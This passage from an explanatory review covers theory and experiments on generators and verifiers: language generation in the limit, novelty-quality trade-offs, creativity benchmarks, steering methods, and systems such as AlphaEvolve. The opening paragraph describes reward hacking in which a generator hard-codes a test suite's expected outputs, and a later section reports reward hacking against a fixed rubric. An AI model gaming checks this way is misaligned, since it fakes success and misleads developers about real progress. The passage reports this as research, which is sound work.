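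Still, a verifier that rejects unusual solutions lets a generator earn rewards by solving problems in the usual way. A verifier that accepts too much lets it earn rewards without solving them, for example by writing a test suite's expected outputs into the code. Developers can't detect this reward hacking from the training reward, because it keeps rising, as the score does with overoptimised reward models in best-of-N. They need to run a stricter check on a sample of the accepted answers and repeat it during training, because the mix of wrong answers keeps changing.

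## Does theory say that breadth and correctness must conflict?

The training methods in the last section narrowed their generators even when every verdict was correct, and theorists have asked whether any method could avoid this. In most cases, a generator that learns only from correct examples cannot become fully reliable and still be able to produce every correct output, but it can if it also learns from incorrect examples labeled as such.

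### Learning from valid examples alone

The main theoretical model is language generation in the limit. In this model, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, which could be sentences, programs or proofs. The generator is given a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. An opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and shows its strings one at a time without repeats, eventually showing every string in K. After each one, the generator must produce a string that the opponent has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid, and it succeeds if, from some point on, they all belong to K.

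An older problem, which E. Mark Gold posed in the 1960s, requires the learner to name K itself. According to *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025), Gold and Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for all but very restricted collections.

Suppose one candidate is the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and each of the others starts at some negative number and contains every whole number above it. If −5 is the lowest number shown so far, the learner might guess that K starts there. But if K contains all whole numbers, the opponent can wait for that guess, show −6, wait for the learner to guess that K starts at −6, and continue this way forever. A learner that always guesses "all whole numbers" would be right in this case, but it is wrong whenever K has a lowest number.

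In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that producing valid strings is much easier than naming the language, and that a generator can produce them for every countable collection of languages. In the example, the generator can always output a number larger than any the opponent has shown, which is valid because every candidate language contains it. This generator makes no mistakes, but it never produces a new negative number.

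Their general algorithm has a similar weakness. It keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and draws its outputs from further and further down the chain. After a finite time, K is somewhere in the chain. Once the algorithm has moved past K, it draws only from subsets of K, so its outputs are valid. But it can never determine whether it has passed K, so it keeps descending, and its outputs may come from a share of the valid strings that shrinks toward zero.

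### Why full breadth is out of reach

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a different algorithm could avoid this narrowing. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections none can. In their main version, the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every valid string some chance of appearing. A trained generator's range is the set of strings it could produce. The generator is consistent if the probability that its range contains anything invalid or already seen falls to zero as the number of examples grows. It has breadth if the probability that its range contains every unseen valid string rises to one as the number of examples grows.

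No generator can have both consistency and breadth if the theorem's two conditions hold. The first is that no learner could identify K from examples, which is true of most interesting collections. The second is that a program can determine whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that this holds for any generator that writes one token at a time with a finite computation for each, which includes language models, even those that call other programs. Later proofs by the same researchers, and by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, do not need the second condition, though they slightly change the first.

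The proof shows that the range of a generator with both properties would be exactly the unseen part of K, so a learner could eventually identify K by testing each candidate language against that range. Gold and Angluin had already shown that such identification is impossible.

In the example with whole numbers, the opponent can start by showing numbers from −5 upwards. K might contain only these numbers, so the range of a consistent generator with breadth must at some point be exactly the unseen numbers from −5 upwards. The opponent then shows −6 and continues with numbers from −6 upwards until the range has adjusted again. If this goes on forever, the opponent shows every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers. But each time the generator adjusted its range, it excluded infinitely many of them. A generator that never narrowed its range in this way would produce invalid numbers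 if K did stop at −5.

Kalavasis and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement that lets a consistent generator omit any finite number of valid strings. This did not help generators that eventually stop changing. In the example, each narrowed range leaves out infinitely many numbers, so being allowed to omit finitely many makes no difference.

These results concern what happens with unlimited examples. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) derived a bound for a finite number, n, under assumptions about the facts and the training data. As Kalavasis and colleagues summarise it,

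share of false outputs ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − 1/√n.

A calibrated model assigns each kind of statement roughly the probability it has in the true distribution. If 20% of the facts appear only once among 10,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated model produces falsehoods at least 19% of the time. It could produce fewer falsehoods by restricting itself to facts that appear often in the examples, but it would then be miscalibrated and would neglect rare facts.

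### What invalid examples add

A result of Gold's implies that the conflict disappears for every countable collection if the generator also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. A learner can guess the first candidate on the numbered list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K differs from K on at least one string, and the learner drops the candidate once that string appears with its label. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually settles on K and can produce anything in it. In the example, a single label showing that −6 is invalid rules out the set of all whole numbers, which no number of valid examples could do. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the probability of failure can decrease exponentially with the number of labelled examples.

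Verifiers supply this kind of information, so Kalavasis and colleagues take the result as evidence for training models on feedback after they have learned from text. If the verifier can check any string without error, no learning is necessary. A program can go through all strings in order of length and output the ones that pass. It never makes an error and eventually outputs every valid string, but the search takes too long to be practical because there are more than 10^30 strings of 100 binary digits.

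The theorem assumes that all labels are correct and that every string eventually gets one. With the strategy just described, one false rejection would permanently eliminate K. Verifiers used in training also label only what the generator writes, rather than every string. The theorem shows that complete, correct labels provide enough information for both breadth and correctness, but the losses of coverage in the last section show that common training methods do not make full use of the information they have.

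### Settling for a share of the valid strings

Full breadth is a severe requirement, because it counts a single missing string as a failure. Kleinberg and Wei asked instead what share of K a generator produces over its whole run. If O is the set of all valid strings it ever outputs, and the strings of K have a fixed order, they look at

|O ∩ {first N strings of K}| / N

as N grows. The upper density is the highest level to which this share keeps returning, and the lower density is the lowest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have an upper density of zero.

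A generator can do much better by taking risks only when the evidence favours a broad language. Suppose that one candidate contains all positive whole numbers, and that the others each contain the numbers from 1 to some limit j, plus all the powers of two. Powers of two are always valid, but they make up only 20 of the first million numbers, so a generator that outputs nothing else has zero density if K contains every positive number. A better rule is to output the smallest number that neither side has used whenever the opponent shows a number that is not a power of two, and to output an unused power of two at all other times. If K has a limit j, the opponent can trigger at most j of these risky guesses, so the generator makes only finitely many errors. If K contains every positive number, the opponent keeps triggering them forever, and the generator produces at least about half of the numbers.

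The generator cannot guarantee more than half, because the opponent can always show the smallest unused number and so take every second one. This limit exists because the generator gets no credit for strings the opponent has already shown, and it would apply even if the generator knew K.

Kleinberg and Wei proved that an algorithm can achieve a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection. Proving this in general is much harder than in the example because candidate languages can approach one another in many nested layers. In a follow-up, they raised the guarantee to the optimal 1/2. These results don't contradict the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, because that theorem concerns the generator's range at a given moment, while density counts everything it has produced over time.

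The difference matters for a generator that must commit to one candidate language at each step. In the example, such a generator must keep returning to candidates that contain almost none of the positive numbers, in case K is one of them. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that also identifies K exactly, infinitely often, so its breadth keeps changing between full and almost none.

Density is an average over the whole language, so a density guarantee does not ensure that a generator produces rare kinds of output. A generator could produce half of all positive integers without ever producing a power of two. If unusual correct solutions make up a vanishing share of all correct solutions, a generator can miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

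### Allowing errors forever

The generators above may make only finitely many mistakes, but real language models never stop making them. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue as long as their long-run share of all steps is at most β. This matters for uncountable collections, whose members can't all be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. For countable collections, a generator can already achieve the optimal density with finitely many errors.

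One of their collections uses an infinite tree in which every node has two branches below it and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language is the set of all strings along one path down the tree. Once the opponent shows a string from a node, the generator can safely output the node's other strings. When the opponent uses up the last one, the generator has to guess which branch comes next, and the opponent can then take the other branch. The generator makes one error per node, or 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps and 1,000 in the first 500,500. The error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and continues towards zero, but the errors never stop.

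Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth. For some collections, a generator can make only finitely many errors, but its density is zero whatever error rate is permitted. More generally, for any density α up to 1/2 and any error rate β above zero, they constructed a collection for which α is the highest achievable density at any error rate and β is the lowest achievable error rate at any density. For these collections, a developer can't raise the maximum density by accepting more errors.

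Repetition can also make a generator's error rate misleadingly low. A generator that outputs one valid string 99 times and then one invalid string has an error rate of 1%, but half of its distinct outputs are wrong. The researchers therefore also analyzed generators that are not allowed to repeat an output, and found the same kind of independence.

These results apply less directly to tasks with an exact checker. Programs can be numbered, so the languages that some program can check form a countable collection, and the trade-off is milder for countable collections.

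All these models leave out much of what makes real generation difficult. They put no limit on how long a generator may take to become reliable, and they treat every string as either valid or invalid and all valid strings as equally valuable. They also assume that every example is valid unless it is labelled invalid, but text from the internet contains many errors. But a real generator doesn't face an opponent who picks the worst possible order of examples, so some real tasks may be easier than the impossibility results suggest.

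### Novelty and quality

In the theory of generation in the limit, an output is new if the opponent hasn't shown it, even if it barely differs from the examples. Lav Varshney's *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) instead treats novelty as a matter of degree. It describes creativity as combining familiar elements, and Varshney and Varshney (2023) argue that modern generative AI is creative in this way, implicitly or explicitly.

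The theory starts from an inspiration set, a collection of earlier works in the domain. It defines the novelty of a new work as its Bayesian surprise, which is the relative entropy (the KL divergence of the last section) between the distribution of works in the set before and after adding the new work. Quality is a separate score that depends on the application.

Suppose the set contains ten different recipes. Adding an eleventh, different recipe gives a surprise, measured as KL(old‖new), of ln(11/10), or 0.095, while adding a copy of one of the ten gives 0.026. If the set already contained 1,000 different recipes, a new one would give only 0.001. A new item therefore changes a mature domain less. Varshney found that a domain's maturity directly determines the limit on novelty and quality.

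The limit has a similar form to the capacity-cost relationship in information theory, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information for each permitted cost, such as transmission power. The corresponding curve here gives the highest novelty achievable at each level of quality. The two conflict along this curve partly by definition, because a stricter quality requirement leaves fewer works to choose from and so cannot raise the maximum novelty. The theorem adds the shape of the curve. It doesn't imply that every gain in quality reduces novelty, because a system that falls short of the curve can improve both.

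The basic theorem also assumes a known quality function. Varshney extended the result to diverse audiences and to quality functions estimated from samples. In practice, developers usually write such functions from domain knowledge or train them on labelled examples (Bhattacharjya, Subramanian and Varshney, 2018, *Generalization across Contexts in Unsupervised Computational Creativity*), and either kind can be inaccurate.

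### What checking partial outputs saves

An exact checker removes the conflict in principle, but checking every string takes far too long. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how much time a verifier saves if it can also judge unfinished outputs. Their ideal process verifier accepts a partial string if and only if some continuation would make it valid.

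Suppose a generator writes D binary digits at random and the only valid string is all zeros. With a verifier that checks only finished strings, the system needs 2^D attempts on average, each with D calls to the generator. With a process verifier, which checks partial strings, the system can redraw each digit until the verifier accepts it, which takes two calls per digit on average. For D = 20, the average total falls from about 21 million calls to 40.

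Checking digit by digit also changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. If D = 3 and every string with at least one zero is valid, there are seven valid strings, and the filtered model produces each with a probability of 14.3%. The digit-by-digit method accepts any first two digits. If both are ones, it redraws the third until it gets a zero, so it produces 110 with a probability of 25% and each of the other six strings with a probability of 12.5%.

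The distortion can be much larger. Suppose that a string of 11 binary digits is valid if it starts with zero, and that exactly one string starting with one is also valid. The filtered model would produce that one string less than 0.1% of the time. The digit-by-digit method produces it half the time, because half of its strings begin with one and those have only one valid continuation. A perfect process verifier can therefore make an isolated solution more common. It also never rules out a valid solution, whereas the learned verifiers in Yu, Li and Wang's searches often discarded every promising partial solution.

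However, an ideal process verifier may be impossible to build. In one example from Botta and colleagues, a valid string selects items whose weights add up to an exact total. Checking a finished selection only requires adding up the weights, but finding one is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A fast process verifier would provide such a method, because a program could use it to choose the items one by one. Formal proofs pose the same problem, because Lean can check a finished proof quickly but cannot in general determine whether an unfinished one has a valid continuation.

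Another of their examples shows that even an ideal process verifier cannot make up for a generator with poor coverage. The task is to write D digits with an even number of ones. The generator writes the first D − 1 digits at random, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the first digits match a secret sequence. Botta and colleagues proved that finding a valid output without a process verifier can take at least 2^(D−1) calls on average. A process verifier would not help, because every unfinished string could still end up with an even number of ones, so the verifier would accept them all.

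In experiments, Botta and colleagues trained an imperfect process verifier for a model that writes test cases for Python functions. When the verifier rejected a partial output, the system erased the last few tokens and replaced them with the model's most probable choices. This improved efficiency, accuracy and diversity compared with standard methods, so checking partial outputs doesn't always reduce diversity.

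### When a verifier is better than imitation

A developer can also train a generator without a verifier, using correct solutions from an expert. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared this with training on a verifier's scores for the base model's own attempts. Each method trains on n solutions, and the trained model may write up to H tokens per problem. The model earns one point for each token left in the budget when it reaches a correct solution, and zero if it never reaches one, so the score rewards both success and speed.

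The advantage of the verifier depends on variety in the base model. If the base model's solutions vary, those of an expert close to it vary too, and some reach the answer directly while others wander. A model that imitates them without scores also learns the wandering. In the worst case, its shortfall from the best expert is at least of the order of H/√n. For a verifier-based method, Setlur and colleagues proved an upper limit of the order of

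H / (c₀n),

where c₀ is the smallest probability, over all problems, that the base model's solution scores well above its own average for that problem. They call a model anti-concentrated if this probability isn't too small. Variety by itself is insufficient, because training needs some unusually good attempts to reinforce.

If H and n are both 10,000 and we ignore constants and logarithms, imitation falls short by 100 points. The verifier-based method falls short by at most 10 points if c₀ is 10%, but if c₀ is 1%, the limit rises to 100 and the method has no guaranteed advantage. Only correct solutions can score above average, so for any problem the base model can solve, c₀ is no higher than the base rate. The guarantee is therefore weakest for problems with rare correct answers, unless the developer collects many more samples. With a million samples and c₀ at 1%, imitation would fall short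 by 10 points and the verifier-based method by at most 1.

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on a toy task in which a small language model had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens. Verifier-based training did better than imitation when the base model's solutions varied widely, but worse when they varied little. The learned verifier was less accurate in the second case, and the researchers suspect that the base model also produced too few unusually good attempts.

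The theorem assumes that the n training attempts are scored correctly and that new problems are of the same kind as the training problems. It also limits the comparison to experts whose solutions are fairly close to what the base model already writes, so imitating a much stronger model could work better than the theorem suggests. Like the yes-or-no rewards in the last section, the score doesn't measure variety, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model keeps the variety that gave verifier-based training its advantage.

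## How do novelty and quality trade off in measured creative work?

Varshney's theorem limits how novel a work of a given quality can be, but a system that falls short of this limit can still improve in both novelty and quality. In most experiments with language models, a system's more novel outputs tend to be less useful or less often correct. This relationship is only moderately strong, though, and some models and training methods achieve much more novelty than others with little loss of quality.

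### How researchers score novelty

The most common novelty score is the distance between two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings. If θ is the angle between the embeddings, the distance is 100 × (1 − cos θ), which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 100 if they are at right angles. Rarity scores count how many other people or models gave the same answer, so they depend on who else took part. Human judges can also rate novelty directly. They may know of similar ideas that no reference set contains, but they can only compare an idea with those they have come across.

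A novelty score used alone gives high marks to random output. The Divergent Association Task, a test that psychologists designed for people, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the average embedding distance between the first seven valid nouns. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave this test to 15 models released between 2022 and 2025. No model family scored higher than a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary database.

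The test is also easy to game. For *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple algorithm that chooses words by their embedding distances. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models averaged 81.1.

A model can score high on the word-distance test and still repeat itself. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in that study, but 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar". Neither this test nor three related ones significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts were. Of the four, the word-distance test best predicted how well models did on creative writing benchmarks, so it does measure something relevant to single pieces of work.

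### Counting novelty only when the answer fits

Nakajima and colleagues changed the test so that random words would fail. In their conditional version, the model must name ten nouns that are related to a cue word but as different as possible from each other. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Appropriateness is the average similarity between the nouns and the cue. A model's novelty counts only if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is significantly higher than that of random nouns.

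Smaller, faster models generally had higher novelty scores, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. No model family was best at both. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that scale, instruction tuning and safety training make models' answers more predictable, but they compared existing models, which also differ in many other ways.

The claim that small models are more creative depends heavily on the threshold for appropriateness. All 15 models passed it, and appropriateness above the threshold doesn't affect the score, so the final ranking is by novelty alone. A model can improve its score by choosing words less related to the cue, as long as they are still somewhat more relevant than random ones. A stricter threshold might have favoured the larger models.

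Novelty rankings also depend on the embedding model. Three embedding models gave similar rankings of the language models, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. The ranking from a fourth, BERT, did not correlate significantly with the others.

### Novelty in working programs

Code allows a stricter test of quality because a computer can run it. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a program's novelty score by 1 if it passes its tests and by 0 if it fails, so a program must be both correct and unusual to score well. The novelty score, which can be as high as 3, combines embedding distance with a comparison of short character sequences, so copying a program with small edits earns little credit.

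The benchmark's two parts correspond to two of Boden's types of creativity. The 1,308 recombination problems require a program that merges techniques from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms. The program's novelty is its average distance from the programs it draws on. The 551 exploration problems ban the obvious approach to a task, and often the next few approaches too. For these, novelty is the distance from a solution written without the bans.

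Scale helped recombination more than exploration. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, did better than earlier models at recombination but slightly worse at exploration. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models store more patterns to combine, but are also more likely to produce the usual solution when a problem requires a different one. Letting models reason at length helped exploration and made almost no difference to recombination.

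Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones wrote more correct programs, but their average novelty levelled off or fell. The average includes failed programs, and small models write many programs that differ from the reference because they are wrong, so part of the fall may reflect fewer errors rather than less creativity.

Wang and colleagues also tried two evolutionary methods, AlphaEvolve and GEPA, which repeatedly change a prompt and keep the versions that work best. The table shows AlphaEvolve's effect on two models.

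| Model and method | Recombination: pass@1 | Recombination: novelty | Exploration: pass@1 | Exploration: novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 1.56 | 4.1% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with AlphaEvolve | 10.8% | 1.53 | 5.2% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.4% | 1.64 | 23.5% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with AlphaEvolve | 39.0% | 1.66 | 26.6% | 0.69 |

The same method made Qwen's programs more often correct but slightly less novel, and improved Gemini's on both measures.

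Dividing a model's creativity score by its pass@1 gives the average novelty of the programs that passed. With the original prompt, Gemini's passing programs average 1.40 on recombination problems, below the 1.64 average for all its programs, and 0.72 on exploration problems, above the overall average of 0.63. Qwen shows the reverse pattern, with passing programs more novel than average on recombination (1.82) and less novel on exploration (0.36). The comparison is rough because the passing programs mostly solve easier problems, but it shows no sign of a fixed relationship between correctness and novelty.

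*CreativeBench* and the conditional word test both require novelty and quality, but they favour models of different sizes. The word test gives no credit for quality above a low threshold, so small models tend to score higher than large ones. *CreativeBench* multiplies novelty by correctness, which favours large models because correctness varies much more between models than novelty does.

### How strong is the trade-off?

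Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, asked people to rate unusual uses that language models had proposed for everyday objects such as a brick or a paperclip. Before the researchers modified the models, utility had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. Differences in originality therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in utility. If the ratings follow a joint normal distribution, about 17% of ideas are above average in both originality and utility, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. A verifier that could recognise these ideas would need to check about six ideas, on average, to find one.

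*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern within groups but not between them. The study compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models, mainly GPT-4.1 and o3 (both from 2025), with 341 from human teams. The tasks included reducing plastic waste and coping with an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Five trained judges rated each idea without knowing its source. The researchers scaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score.

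| Source of ideas | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of models | 0.532 | 0.583 | 0.297 |
| Human teams | 0.309 | 0.569 | 0.151 |

The models' ideas were far more novel than the human teams' ideas and about equally useful, so many more of the models' ideas were both novel and useful. Single models also outscored the human teams, with average creativity scores between 0.253 and 0.306, so teamwork explains only a small part of the difference.

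Within each group, though, more novel ideas still tended to be less useful. For the models, average novelty times average usefulness is 0.310, but the average of each idea's novelty times its usefulness is only 0.297. This can happen only if novelty and usefulness are negatively correlated. The published confidence intervals imply a correlation of roughly −0.5 for the models' ideas and about the same for people's. A better generator raised average novelty without removing the trade-off among its own ideas.

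Changes to the teams often raised either novelty or usefulness and lowered the other. When Hu and colleagues gave all the GPT-4.1 agents in a team the same persona, drawn from a real participant, usefulness rose from 0.534 to 0.587 and novelty fell from 0.541 to 0.461, while overall creativity hardly changed. The main exception was a discussion format in which GPT-4.1 agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. Creativity rose from 0.212 without discussion to 0.308 with this format, because novelty rose much more than usefulness fell. The same format made little difference to o3, which already reasons at length before answering.

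The comparison with people has limits. About half of the human teams' members were students, and the teams had 12 minutes per task. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in a standard style to hide its source, which may have changed how some ideas came across. The judges rated usefulness from a description of about 100 words, and nobody tried the ideas out.

Models can also produce ideas that seem novel individually but resemble other models' ideas. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on Kombine, a benchmark in which they must find surprising but valid connections between unrelated things and propose inventions based on them. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 noted that barnacles live on whales and dust mites live on mattresses. It then proposed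 adapting a vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales.

The 75 people who took the same test scored lower than nearly every model. But one in five of the models' inventions shared at least two invented properties with another model's answer to the same item. This overlap was 2.3 times as likely between models from the same company. It was also 14 times as likely when models had to blend two things into a new one as when they had to draw an analogy, and models did worst at blending. Humans and models drew on different regions of meaning, so a user who wants variety may gain more from adding people than from adding another model.

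### Temperature and steering

Many users try to make a model more creative by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses unlikely words. If the model gives a word probability p, sampling at temperature T uses a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the model has three possible next words with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. These probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 59%, 25% and 16% at T = 1.5. A higher temperature makes every unlikely word more probable, whether original or wrong, and never changes which words the model ranks as more likely than others.

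Experiments confirm that raising the temperature doesn't reliably increase novelty. On the original word-distance test, Nakajima and colleagues found that higher temperatures raised novelty for some model families and lowered it for others. On the version with cue words, novelty rose noticeably for several small models but stayed almost flat for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Post-training may have concentrated these models' probability so strongly on a few answers that a higher temperature hardly affects them, though the experiment can't rule out other causes. High temperatures can also produce unusable output. GPT-4 gave invalid answers to 13% of the cues at a temperature of 1.5.

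*CreativityNeuro* changes the model itself. The researchers run it on short prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and calculate how much each parameter contributes to each response. They then strengthen the parameters that matter for the creative prompts but not for the others. The method requires no further training or examples of creative work.

On the word-distance test, this raised six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to the 94th percentile of human scores on average. It outperformed changes to temperature and other sampling settings, and also creative prompts, which reached the 88th percentile. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried nearly a hundred settings or more per model and reported the best.

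The human ratings are better evidence, because the researchers chose the settings on the word test and then applied them to other tasks. When the modified models suggested uses for everyday objects, originality rose by 0.36 standard deviations on average and surprise by 0.43, but utility fell. One highly rated suggestion was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba. The modified models also repeated themselves less. On the distance test, the share of words that came from each model's ten most frequent words fell from about 26% to 15%.

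Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by about three percentage points. When the researchers tried to protect the parameters that matter for factual questions, accuracy fell slightly further.

Schapiro and colleagues tested whether the method had done more than trade utility for originality by measuring the volume of combinations of originality, surprise and utility that the ideas covered. This volume was 15% larger after the change, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The study therefore shows that steering can move a model along the trade-off, but does not establish whether it can improve the trade-off.

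### Training a model to suggest directions

Reinforcement learning usually makes successful outputs more likely to recur, which is a problem if the aim is novelty. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. Their method, creative priming, trains a second model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each prompt. The model that writes the final answer reads the primer but does not change during training.

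The primer model earns a high reward only if the answers are good, unlike the original model's answers, and different from each other. The reward also depends on the primers being clear and varied, because otherwise the primer model could give the same advice every time. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one primer suggested describing a single object that should not exist there. The answer described an obsidian tablet with glowing metal in its cracks.

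The researchers compared priming with two methods that train the answering model directly. Diversified GRPO rewards quality and embedding distance, while DARLING uses a classifier to identify answers that are really different. All the models were versions of Qwen3-8B, and each wrote 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The table's last column gives the number of distinct answers that also passed thresholds for quality and for deviation from the original model.

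| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Deviation (out of 100) | Distinct answers | Distinct, good and novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | – | 18.1 | – |
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 13.1 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Priming still lowered quality by about five points. Its individual answers were no better or more unusual than DARLING's, so its advantage came from variety. Some of that variety might come from the set-up, because each of the 64 answers had its own primer, while the directly trained models received the same prompt 64 times. However, the untrained primer model also had a separate primer for each answer and produced only 4.5 answers that met all the requirements, so most of the gain came from training.

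Using 64 answers per prompt instead of eight did not close the gap for direct training. Diversified GRPO's answers deviated further from the original model, but quality fell to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers fell to 24.5. This supports the idea of a creative paradox for that method, although DARLING, which also rewards answers directly, did much better.

The trained primer model also worked with four commercial models that weren't used in its training. With the primer, these models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and measured quality stayed the same or rose slightly. A developer who can't retrain a large model can therefore still use a primer to make its answers more varied.

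### A model that judges its own stories

Creative priming relies on other models to judge quality. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rubric Curriculum RL* whether a model could improve its fiction using only its own judgement. This requires the model to recognise a good story more reliably than it can write one.

In one experiment, small Qwen3 models wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. Choosing among eight stories this way takes 28 comparisons. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. This is a generation-verification gap, although GPT-5.2 is a fallible judge and may share some of the smaller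 models' preferences.

A common way to use such judgements in training is to score each story against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria for good writing. Motwani and colleagues tried this and found reward hacking. The training score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently win more comparisons with the original model's.

Their alternative changes both the form of the judgement and its target:

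1. The model being trained writes a group of stories for one prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's score on that criterion is the share of the other stories it beats.
3. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a new criterion. The newest one receives half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

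Suppose there are two criteria and eight stories in a group. A story that beats six of the other seven on the new criterion and three on the old one gets a reward of ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.64.

If the judge always picks a winner, the average reward in every group is one half, however good the stories are. Unlike a rubric score, this average can't approach a maximum at which all the stories look equally good. The model has to keep outdoing its own current stories, and a trick that all of them use no longer earns an advantage. The new criteria also give the model less time to exploit the judge's weaknesses on any one criterion. But developers can no longer tell from the training reward whether the stories are improving, so they need an outside judge.

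The next table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The FictionBench score is how often GPT-5.2 preferred a model's stories to the original model's. The Mazur benchmark measures how well a story uses a set of required elements. Entropy, given relative to the original model, measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible words.

| Training | Wins on FictionBench | Mazur score | Entropy ratio |
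|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 80.3 | 0.73 |
| Changing rubric with pairwise comparison | 73.9% | 80.9 | 0.93 |

Human readers preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so the improvement was not limited to language models' ratings. Training with a fixed rubric levelled off after a few hundred steps, while the new method kept improving past 1,000. The new method also raised the score for answers to health questions on the HealthBench benchmark by 14.6%. The size of its advantage over the fixed rubric depends on the measure, however, and was only 0.6 points on the Mazur benchmark.

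The entropy figures contrast with the narrowing that often accompanies reinforcement learning in mathematics and code. Entropy fell by about a quarter with the fixed rubric but by only 7% with the changing one, even though the changing one improved the stories more. However, varied wording alone can keep entropy high, so this result does not show that the plots were varied or new. The method also rewards only the qualities on its list of criteria, so a story that is original in some other way gets no reward for it.

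## What have systems with exact checkers discovered?

Unlike a judge of fiction, an exact checker accepts almost no wrong answers, so researchers can let a model make thousands of bad attempts at an unsolved problem and waste only computation. By late 2026, they had used such checkers to improve many mathematical constructions and resolve dozens of open conjectures, and a mathematician working with an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

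### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by evolving programs that produce them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe its loop:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs from its population.
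3. A language model rewrites them, drawing on the earlier programs and on any advice from the user.
4. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the better ones become the parents of later programs.

Because the system keeps a population and not just the current leader, several approaches can develop side by side. (Some systems go further and deliberately keep an archive of varied solutions.)

One example is the problem of finding a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or cycles of length four. A traditional search adds or removes one edge at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that constructs the graph. The best graph is highly symmetric, so a short program can describe it, while many of the graphs on which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck have no short description. Searching among programs therefore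 favours objects with short descriptions, which helps when the best solution has one.

Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing an edge in a graph, so Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that are themselves search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. A single call to the model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely tend to do well at first, while programs that make small refinements tend to do well later.

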